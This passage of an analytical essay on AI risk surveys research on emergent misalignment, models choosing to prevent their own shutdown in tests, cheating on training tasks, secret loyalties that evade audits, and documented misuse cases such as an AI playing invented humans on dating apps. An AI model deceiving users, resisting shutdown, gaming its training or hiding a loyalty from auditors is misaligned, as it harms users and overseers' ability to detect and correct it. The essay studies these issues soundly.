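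| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed at random would choose the bad action half the time, so 51% is no evidence of a preference for bad behaviour, and 45% isn't far from guessing either. The fall to 9% is much more striking. Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, so developers can make treachery less likely without removing every example of treacherous AI from the training data. But the test shows only which written answer a model picks, not what it would do if it could really prevent its own shutdown.

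Some of the difference survived later fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if a model has seen plenty of it. They also found that some other ways of adding bad text had a lasting effect. Even so, pretraining looks like an unpredictable way to make a model behave badly, and it takes far more computing than fine-tuning. Each of their models took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips.

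### Training bad behaviour in

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, paired with answers that contained security holes. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly much more widely.

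Researchers at OpenAI soon reproduced the result. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with about 6,000 questions in each. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Good advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Bad advice had the same effect on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the effect can't be due only to fine-tuning weakening the model's refusals.

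Later experiments found the effect in many other models, at very different rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) asked three fine-tuned models 168 questions, eight times each. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% after training on bad medical advice, 27.3% after advice about sports and 34.5% after advice about money. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial material raised the rate for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from zero to 40.7%. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* showed the effect in a model with only half a billion weights.

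These rates are hard to compare, because researchers ask different questions and usually rely on another AI model to judge the answers. Domingues and colleagues therefore put eight open-weight models through the same tests. They fine-tuned each one on 13 sets of bad examples, which made 104 fine-tuned models, and looked for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and help with weapons. They had 3,202 test questions and left out any on the subject of the training examples. Their score for each behaviour was

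score = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

where *r* is the share of answers that showed the behaviour before fine-tuning and *r*′ is the share afterwards. A model that went from 20% bad answers to 60% would score 0.5, because it went half of the way to giving nothing but bad answers. The average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, from the French company Mistral, to 0.001 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. When the researchers trained the models on good answers to the same questions, the scores stayed close to zero.

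The two newest models had the lowest scores, which may mean that developers have become better at preventing the effect. But Qwen3.8-27B's near-zero score could also be due to its unusual design and the fact that fine-tuning left a large part of the network untouched. Google's Gemma-4-31B, the other new model, had a low average score of 0.079 but still became markedly more deceptive. The researchers also trained each combination only once, so a second attempt might have given different results.

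### Why the behaviour spreads

The cause of emergent misalignment matters to anyone who wants to prevent or exploit it. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the ordinary model behave badly, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. On this account, a model has already learned from its pretraining text how villains talk, and training on bad examples leads it to act like one. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar patterns in four open-weight models to web pages about villainous characters and domination. A developer could try to filter out such pages, but would lose a lot of fiction too.

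*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that fine-tuning turns the whole model malicious. The researchers used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar 822 questions were to the training examples. The more closely a question resembled the examples, the more malicious the answer was after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no such pattern. The effect of fine-tuning was about half as strong on average when the researchers presented the same training examples as computer code instead of advice or ordinary conversation.

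*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that minor features of the training examples made a large difference. A few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this apparent cure came from a difference in the length of the answers. This is a reason for caution about the most hopeful result from OpenAI, where about 200 good examples were enough to reverse the damage from training on insecure code. Even if that result holds, it helps only when the person who has the model knows about the problem and wants to fix it.

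### A harmful but dependable system

A person who trains a model for crime or a coup wants it to harm other people and serve him. Most of these experiments produced models that would be much less useful to him. For example, a model that gives dangerous medical advice to everyone will also give it to its owner. In the tests by Domingues and colleagues, the share of answers that made sense fell in all eight models, by 23 percentage points in Ministral-3-14B and by more than 26 in Qwen3-8B. Ministral-3-14B also scored almost seven points lower on tests of general ability.

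The owner may also not know all the ways his model's behaviour has changed. The researchers compared pairs of fine-tuned models that gave the same share of bad answers to the eight questions most often used to test for misalignment. In 68% of these pairs, the models differed substantially in at least one kind of behaviour, most often deception. An owner who tested his new model with a few questions could easily miss that it had also become more likely to lie to him.

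How a model behaves in conversation may also be a poor guide to how it behaves when carrying out tasks, which is a concern for careful developers as well as for plotters. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Anthropic's researchers found emergent misalignment in a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it carried out tasks on its own.

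None of this rules out a dependable harmful model. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* reports models that gave bad medical advice but answered other questions normally, after training designed to leave their other behaviour unchanged. A later paper by the same team, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, found that broad bad behaviour was more stable and easier for a model to learn than the narrow kind, so a trainer has to work against that tendency. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no good way of keeping the behaviour narrow.

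Training a model in one bad habit tends to give it others, which is an obstacle for an amateur but probably not for a skilled team with time to test its work. Progress in safety could make the team's job easier. If new models can learn one bad habit without picking up others, accidents will be less common, but it will also be easier to train in exactly the habit a plotter wants.

### Who has actually done it

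Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, is the most detailed public record of recent cases. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By its account, the actors fall into four groups:

| What the actor did | Examples |
|---|---|
| Trained a model of its own | Russian freelancers building attack drones |
| Trained on the outputs of someone else's model | Seven Chinese AI developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek |
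| Ran a model on its own machines | Mali's state intelligence service |
| Used Claude through Anthropic's service | Spies, data thieves, propagandists, police units and a dating-app studio |

Using Claude was by far the most common approach. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine, with AI agents that rewrote its malware whenever security software detected it. One French-speaking activist attacked 42 organisations, including political parties and media outlets, and got into at least 14. Security offices in China and Iran used Claude to compile reports on dissidents. Claude refused some of these users' requests but fulfilled many.

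The dating-app case shows that someone who wants to deceive people with AI may need to do little training. A Chinese studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real people in two weeks in April 2026. Its apps told users that everyone on them was human. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange that Anthropic examined. A careful developer can exclude lying to users about being human, but it also sells a model that can play characters, and the model can't always distinguish role-play from deception.

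Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, so they are weak evidence of how common misuse is. Anthropic earlier analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them used AI to write malware. But someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home will not appear in Anthropic's records, so the finding that most misusers just used Claude is partly a result of Anthropic seeing only Claude users.

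Even so, many criminals went to considerable trouble to get Claude. Some stole access from paying customers, and a market in stolen accounts has developed. One Russian-speaking group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed. These criminals evidently preferred a leading model with safeguards to a weaker one without them. That makes it less likely that many criminals are secretly training their own models, though it doesn't rule it out.

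Influence campaigns also show that access to a good model doesn't guarantee results. Most of the propaganda Anthropic found attracted few real readers. The propaganda did best where state radio and television stations broadcast it.

### The few who trained something

The case of the Russian freelancers comes closest to showing people training AI on behaviours others exclude. They trained an image-recognition model on footage of fighting in Ukraine to tell "enemy" targets from "friendly" ones, and designed their drones to choose targets, including people, and attack without a human decision. They used Claude to write much of the software and tested parts of it on real hardware. They claimed to have Russian state funding, which Anthropic couldn't confirm. Their image model was small and specialised, so the case shows that people will train AI to kill, but not whether they could corrupt a frontier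 model.

In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Part of it writes a file on the owner of any phone number, and the consultant had the warrant requirement removed from that part. Anthropic banned the account, but this didn't stop the finished system, which uses models running on the government's own computers. The government needed a few months of help from Claude, but it didn't have to train a frontier model or keep its access to one.

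The largest cases involve copying. Anthropic says that Alibaba had more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 and used Claude's outputs to help train the Qwen models. It attributes 23 million exchanges over the same months to Moonshot AI, and more than 12 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports these claims as accusations, which is sensible because Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on exports to China.

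If the accusation is true, the companies broke Anthropic's rules to make better products, which is different from training a model to deceive or kill. Anthropic argues that copying is still dangerous because the student model gains the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic's research suggests that a student model can become better at dangerous biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. The danger depends on whether the student model's developer adds its own safeguards.

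One of these companies, Zhipu, seems to have wanted hacking ability in particular. Anthropic says that Zhipu first tried to copy it from Claude Fable, gave up because of that model's stronger safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. The case supports both sides of the argument about restraint, because the stronger safeguards protected Claude Fable but Zhipu moved on to models with weaker ones.

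Criminals have also sold chatbots without safeguards. The maker of WormGPT, which appeared in 2023, said he had further trained GPT-J, an open-weight model, on material about malware. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined newer chatbots sold under the same name. One appeared to be xAI's Grok with different instructions, and another was based on Mistral's Mixtral. People can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so a seller has little reason to train a model from scratch.

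### When the developer or the state decides

Companies and governments don't usually see the behaviour they train into AI as unwanted. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies that offer generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that could undermine the state. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should also not train on a source if more than 5% of its content is what the standard defines as illegal or harmful. The Chinese government says these rules protect national security and the public, while critics call them censorship. Excluding sources from training is much the same technique as in *Deep Ignorance*, and it works whether the excluded material is about viruses or a government's crimes.

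The changes to Grok show how quickly one company can change a widely used model's answers. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when replying about unrelated subjects, and xAI said someone had changed its instructions without permission. In July, Grok praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update that had made the chatbot echo extremist posts by users. By xAI's account, both episodes were mistakes and neither involved retraining the model. In June, however, Musk had said xAI would use Grok to rewrite the whole body of human knowledge and then retrain it on the result. He described this as correcting errors and filling gaps, but it would also give one company a great deal of power over what its model presents as true.

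The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense in early 2026 was about permitted uses. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and said current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. The department replied that it had no interest in either, but that a supplier shouldn't decide what the military may lawfully do. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the move in court. OpenAI made its own agreement with the department and said the agreement contained similar limits.

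Whoever was right, the government responded by pressuring a company that already had a frontier model and making an agreement with another company, rather than by training a model without the limits. A government that did want a model for illegal purposes would probably start the same way, because pressuring a company is cheaper and faster than building a model. A company's ability to refuse such a customer may therefore matter more than anyone's ability to retrain its model.

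### Secret loyalties

The argument about AI-enabled coups depends on models that serve one person while appearing to serve everyone. In July 2025 users noticed something similar in Grok 4, which sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on contested subjects. However, users could see the searches, and xAI said the behaviour was unintended. xAI said the model had been trying to match the company's views, and changed the model's instructions.

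Researchers have trained secret loyalties into AI models to see whether auditors could find them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights that learned to give unsafe help to a chosen person's cause under particular conditions. The researchers checked 20 answers from each model by hand and found the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of them for the three main sizes. But that is a very small sample, and the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers to extreme questions 70% of the time even without the training. So the experiment is better evidence that auditors can miss a loyalty than that anyone can train one that works reliably.

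Nobody has publicly confirmed a secret loyalty in a model used outside research. This is only slightly reassuring, because auditors who can only question a model may fail to find a secret loyalty, and an insider who had trained one into a model would have strong reason to keep quiet.

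## How many actors could build advanced AI under restrictions

Governments could monitor every organisation able to train a dangerous AI model if there were only five, but if there were five thousand, somebody would probably evade monitoring, which would strengthen both the training claim and the inevitability claim. The number depends on what building such a model requires. Only a few companies can train a frontier model from scratch, but far more people can download a slightly older model and fine-tune it.

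### What a frontier model takes

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Few companies can supply them. The American company Nvidia will produce about 6 million AI chips in 2026, but it relies on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture them. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon. Google has its own chips, which the American company Broadcom produces. Governments that could give orders to these companies could cut off almost everyone's supply of the best chips.

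The chips also end up in few places. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, and that new capacity is doubling every nine months. At that rate, roughly half of all existing AI computing capacity is less than nine months old. Stopping the supply of new chips would therefore have a large effect quickly, while every nine months of delay would double the capacity that inspectors had to find.

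China has some big data centres, but they are much smaller than the largest American one. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite pictures to study a site in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. They estimated how much power the buildings could use from the cooling equipment, then used that figure to estimate that the site held the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though the true number could be from 36,000 to 141,000. The site is probably one of the largest in China, and it has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

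Even so, Horinger is big enough to train a powerful model. If each H100's worth of chips does between 4 × 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the site could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in two to five weeks. That is a hundred times the cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The chip shortage does more to limit how many experiments Chinese developers can run and how many customers they can serve. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that in July 2026 Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity.

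Electricity is the one ingredient China may find easier to provide. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast power construction programme that could help China narrow the gap. Plentiful power makes inefficient chips more tolerable, though it can't replace missing ones.

Money and skilled staff tend to go where the chips are. Dan Wang points out in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American AI companies can earn far more than Chinese ones and therefore hire many of the world's best engineers. Some are Chinese researchers who move to the United States for the pay and for access to more computing power.

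Data is probably the least concentrated ingredient. Much pretraining text comes from the public internet, and specialist firms sell the examples that developers use in later training. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, reports that American firms sell these examples to Chinese developers, and argues that the US government could use existing law to stop the sales.

Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counts four substantial providers of closed models. Adding the leading Chinese developers and a few other large American companies gives perhaps 10 to 20 organisations that could train a model at or near the frontier. If each had a 1% chance per year of building a dangerous model, as in the earlier illustration, the chance that at least one of 15 would build one is about 14% a year. That is too high to ignore, but 15 organisations with huge data centres are far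 easier to find than thousands of people with a few chips each.

### How far behind open-weight models are

People who can't train a frontier model can wait for an open-weight one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the wait by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

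The lag in cybersecurity seems to be longer. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the leading open-weight model in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu). It scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

The British government's AI Security Institute published its own estimate for cybersecurity in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, and separated those with public questions from those with secret ones. The estimates differ a good deal:

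| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with secret questions | 8–10 months |

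AISI had measured open-weight models as 6 to 10 months behind in cybersecurity through most of 2025, so by its tests they have been catching up.

The best open-weight models are free to download but expensive to run. Even compressed to half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, which requires at least 18 H100 chips. At 2025 prices, those chips would cost over half a million dollars, though people can rent them by the hour. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that smaller models, able to run on a consumer's graphics chip, match the frontier's performance within a year.

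### What the lags leave out

A lag of three months means that a closed model matched the best open-weight model's current score three months ago. Open-weight developers may take more or less than three months to reach today's frontier. The lag also grows every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December.

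These estimates compare only models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Any such lead matters little for fraud committed with downloaded models, but it matters a lot for the risk of a coup, because the head of an AI company could have a model that outsiders would need much more than three months to match.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones also depend on the test. Open-weight models may do better on public benchmarks because their developers have trained them, deliberately or not, on similar questions. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as drafting short research articles, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks. But Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the Kimi model scored higher at its launch on another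 general index than every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5. Someone arguing for a short or long lag could therefore choose tests that put it anywhere from a few weeks to ten months.

A developer can also lower a model's score on purpose. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks on software and reduced it before releasing the weights. A skilled user might be able to restore that ability by fine-tuning, so a test of the released model may underestimate what people can do with it. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that, even with the reduction, the model did about as well as Anthropic's June model on three simulated networks built for testing hackers.

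A model doesn't have to be the most capable to do some kinds of harm. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model used the fixes to work out how to attack six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each and without human help. The researchers couldn't repeat this with Google's Chrome. Several closed models were better at hacking than GLM-5.3, but that wouldn't protect someone whose browser hadn't yet received the fixes.

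A model's lag in ability also doesn't show how strong its safeguards are. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, refused none of the hacking and biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. A criminal would have very few safeguards to remove before using such a model.

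### US export controls as a test

Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them. These restrictions are the closest thing to a real test of whether governments can hold back a capable country that wants advanced AI.

They have held back Chinese chipmaking a great deal. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia, and that its best chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. In total, Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, can't buy the machines that make the densest chips, and China probably won't have its own until after 2030. Huawei is trying to compensate by making bigger chips and connecting up to 8,192 of them in one system, although chips far apart in such a system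 exchange data more slowly. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

Chinese models are closer to American ones than the gap in computing power would suggest. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the Chinese company would need about 14 months of progress in methods to make up the difference. Yet Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months, and Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro is shorter still.

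This comparison is crude, partly because American companies use much of their compute to serve customers. But it suggests that Chinese developers have found ways round the shortage. According to Parekh, they used Nvidia chips smuggled into China, rented Nvidia chips in data centres just outside the country, and trained their models on the outputs of American models.

Chinese companies rent a lot of computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign computing at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei's total output for 2026 would equal about 750,000 H100s if all its chips matched its newest one. So Chinese companies may get more computing power from abroad than Huawei adds in a year. Restrictions on shipping chips to China couldn't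 prevent this, because the chips don't have to enter the country.

It is harder to judge how much smugglers have contributed, because they don't publish accounts. Sellers have a motive to look for ways around the rules or to lobby against them. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) calls the Chinese market for Nvidia's chips "massively lucrative".

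### Copying as a way round the controls

Distillation gets around export controls because a developer can do it over the internet using false accounts, as Hansen (2026) explains in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. In July, Anthropic said Chinese rivals were using distillation to close the gap rapidly, according to Seth (2026) in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

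Training a model on another model's answers, called distillation, saves a developer much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. The developer still needs a capable model to start with and chips to train it. Nobody outside the companies involved knows how much of China's progress is due to distillation.

In November 2026 the US government and American AI companies moved against smuggling, renting and distillation at the same time. The Department of Commerce issued a rule restricting China's remote access to advanced computing, which Kurland (2026) discusses in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*. Hansen wants Congress to go further by passing the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and the government to impose sanctions on developers that copy American models. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models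 could fall up to nine months behind.

Nine months would still be a small gap, given the size of the effort, and the rules may not last. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, discusses two directions for American policy, robust enforcement and a more transactional approach that uses the controls as bargaining chips. Rhodium considers a path between the two more likely than either.

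The controls test some parts of the inevitability claim better than others. China is rich and determined, but after four years of trying it still can't make chips to match the ones it can't buy, so a halt that depended on controlling chips could probably hold for some time. But chip controls alone delay models by months while developers elsewhere keep advancing the frontier. Chinese developers could copy newer American models and rent foreign data centres. If the United States and China halted together, American companies would no longer be producing better models to copy, and both governments would have a reason to stop developers renting data centres abroad. If the United States halted alone, Chinese developers would have no newer American models to copy but could keep using the data centres.

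### China's open-weight models

Most of the best open-weight models come from a few Chinese companies, so decisions made in China largely determine which models everyone else can fine-tune. Fedasiuk argued in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (1 October 2026) that the most powerful Chinese models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable.

Moonshot still released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about a month later, but its future models may stay closed. If no Chinese models had been available on 3 December, the best open-weight model would have been Amazon's Ergo, and Raschka's lag would have been six months instead of three. Thousands of people can corrupt a recent model because a handful of companies keep releasing the weights of new models. Governments that wanted to reduce the number of people who can do this would have to persuade or regulate very few organisations.

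### How better methods wear away a cap

A simple formula shows how long a cap on compute would hold. Suppose that an ability takes *k* times more compute today than the cap allows. Developers will be able to reach it under the cap after

*t* = ln *k* / (*s* × ln *r*) years

where *r* is the factor by which a normal year of research cuts the compute needed, and *s* is the speed of research compared with normal. If the ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the cap is 10²⁴, *k* is 100. With the threefold rate and research at full speed, *t* is 4.61 / 1.10, or about 4.2 years.

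The threefold rate comes from a draft written in 2025, and AI systems have since taken on more of the research, so it may now be too low. There is a hint of faster progress in Epoch AI's general index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, above the trend for earlier models. But Bogaart and colleagues call this just one data point, and a score on that index can't be converted into a saving in compute. Since the present rate is uncertain, it is worth seeing how long the same cap would last at several rates:

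| Yearly cut in compute needed | Research at full speed | Half speed | One-tenth speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.6 years | 13 years | 66 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | 42 years |
| Fivefold | 2.9 years | 5.7 years | 29 years |
| Tenfold | 2 years | 4 years | 20 years |

Slowing research makes a cap work for much longer. In this example, halving the speed of research adds as much time as making the cap a hundred times stricter, but a cap that strict would outlaw a lot of ordinary computing. This is the best argument for the treaty's restrictions on research, even though they are unwelcome.

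A cap would probably slow research somewhat even without those restrictions, because researchers could no longer test their ideas in very large training runs. But the formula assumes steady progress, and another sudden sevenfold saving like the transformer's would shorten the time by 1.8 years at the threefold rate. Researchers would also keep using existing AI systems to find better methods unless the rules forbade it.

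Many more actors could build advanced AI if training took 10²⁴ FLOP rather than 10²⁶. If a developer is willing to train a model for four months, and each H100 does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 10,000 chips, which would have cost roughly $300 million in 2025. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 100 chips, costing $3 million. Thousands of companies, universities and criminal groups could afford that, and 100 chips are far easier to hide than 10,000. Such a cluster would still exceed the treaty's limit of 16 chips outside monitored sites, but inspectors could enforce the limit only if they found the cluster.

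Small developers could also train their models on the outputs of stronger models that already existed when a halt began. Through this process, called distillation, some of today's frontier abilities would gradually spread to cheaper models even if research stopped completely. The later the halt began, the stronger the models available to copy would be.

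## Whether competition forces developers to race

If only 10 to 20 organisations can train a model near the frontier, the pace of AI depends largely on what they decide. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced slowdowns of their own in September 2026, as ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports, so developers have some choice about their pace. Many people think they have none, because any developer that slowed down would lose to its rivals. The more serious version of this view is that competition limits how far a developer can slow before it has to speed up again.

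### A two-developer example

Suppose that two developers each decide whether to race or to pace. The numbers below are only illustrative, and show what one developer gets from each combination:

| | The other paces | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| This developer paces | 3 | 0 |
| This developer races | 4(1 − *d*) | 1 |

Here *d* is the chance that a developer racing alone causes a disaster and gets nothing. If the other developer races, racing is better because it gives 1 and pacing gives 0. If the other paces, racing gives 4(1 − *d*) on average and pacing gives 3, so racing is better only when *d* is below 1/4. Below that level, racing is the dominant choice, meaning the best one whatever the other developer does. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both developers then race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by pacing.

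Above 1/4, a developer does best by pacing if the other paces. Mutual pacing is then stable, because neither can gain by breaking away. But mutual racing is stable too, so each developer's choice depends on what it expects of the other. If *p* is the chance that the other paces, pacing gives 3*p* on average and racing gives 4(1 − *d*)*p* + (1 − *p*). Pacing is better when

*p* > 1 / (4*d*)

With *d* = 1/2, pacing is the better choice if the other developer is more than 50% likely to pace, and with *d* = 3/4, a one-in-three chance is enough. Once the danger is high enough, the obstacle to pacing is a lack of trust, so it matters whether developers can check on each other.

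As in Grace's game, a worse disaster would lower the dividing line. If a disaster left the developer with minus six units instead of zero, the line would fall from 25% to 10%. In September 2026, one of Anthropic's safety researchers estimated a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, though that estimate covers AI in general, not the risk from one company's haste.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the size of the danger doesn't affect the decision to race. Because a catastrophe would hit every competitor, whoever caused it, each one weighs the same loss whether it races or not, and only the fear of coming second influences its choice. This is correct if one developer's choice doesn't change the risk, for instance because ten others would carry on regardless, but not if two developers could avoid the danger by both holding back. *The AI Race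 is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, also rejects the usual description of the race. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 thought it fanciful to hope for a safety treaty.

### Why more rivals and more knowledge can raise the danger

In the example, a developer can only race or pace. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team choose how careful to be. Their model works as follows:

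1. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI.
4. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high *μ* means skill matters more than cutting corners. Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own level of safety.

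With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams raise the danger because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. When nobody knows any team's capability, each of five teams expects to win a fifth of the time, compared with half the time for each of two. A team in the larger race therefore has less reason to be careful, while taking less care improves its chances of winning by the same amount.

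Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because teams can tell when they need to take risks. A team that knows it is weak will compensate by taking fewer precautions. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's choice of safety level depends on its lead over the second team. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, because the second team could profitably overtake a more careful leader.

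Extra teams can make the race slightly safer, however, if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *μ* = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can also be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

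In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams knew almost nothing, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores, and outside testers rank new models soon after release, so companies know much more about their rivals. Under their model, this should make the race more dangerous. But each team in the model chooses its safety level only once, so it can't slow down in response to a rival that has slowed down.

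### Models in which developers can respond

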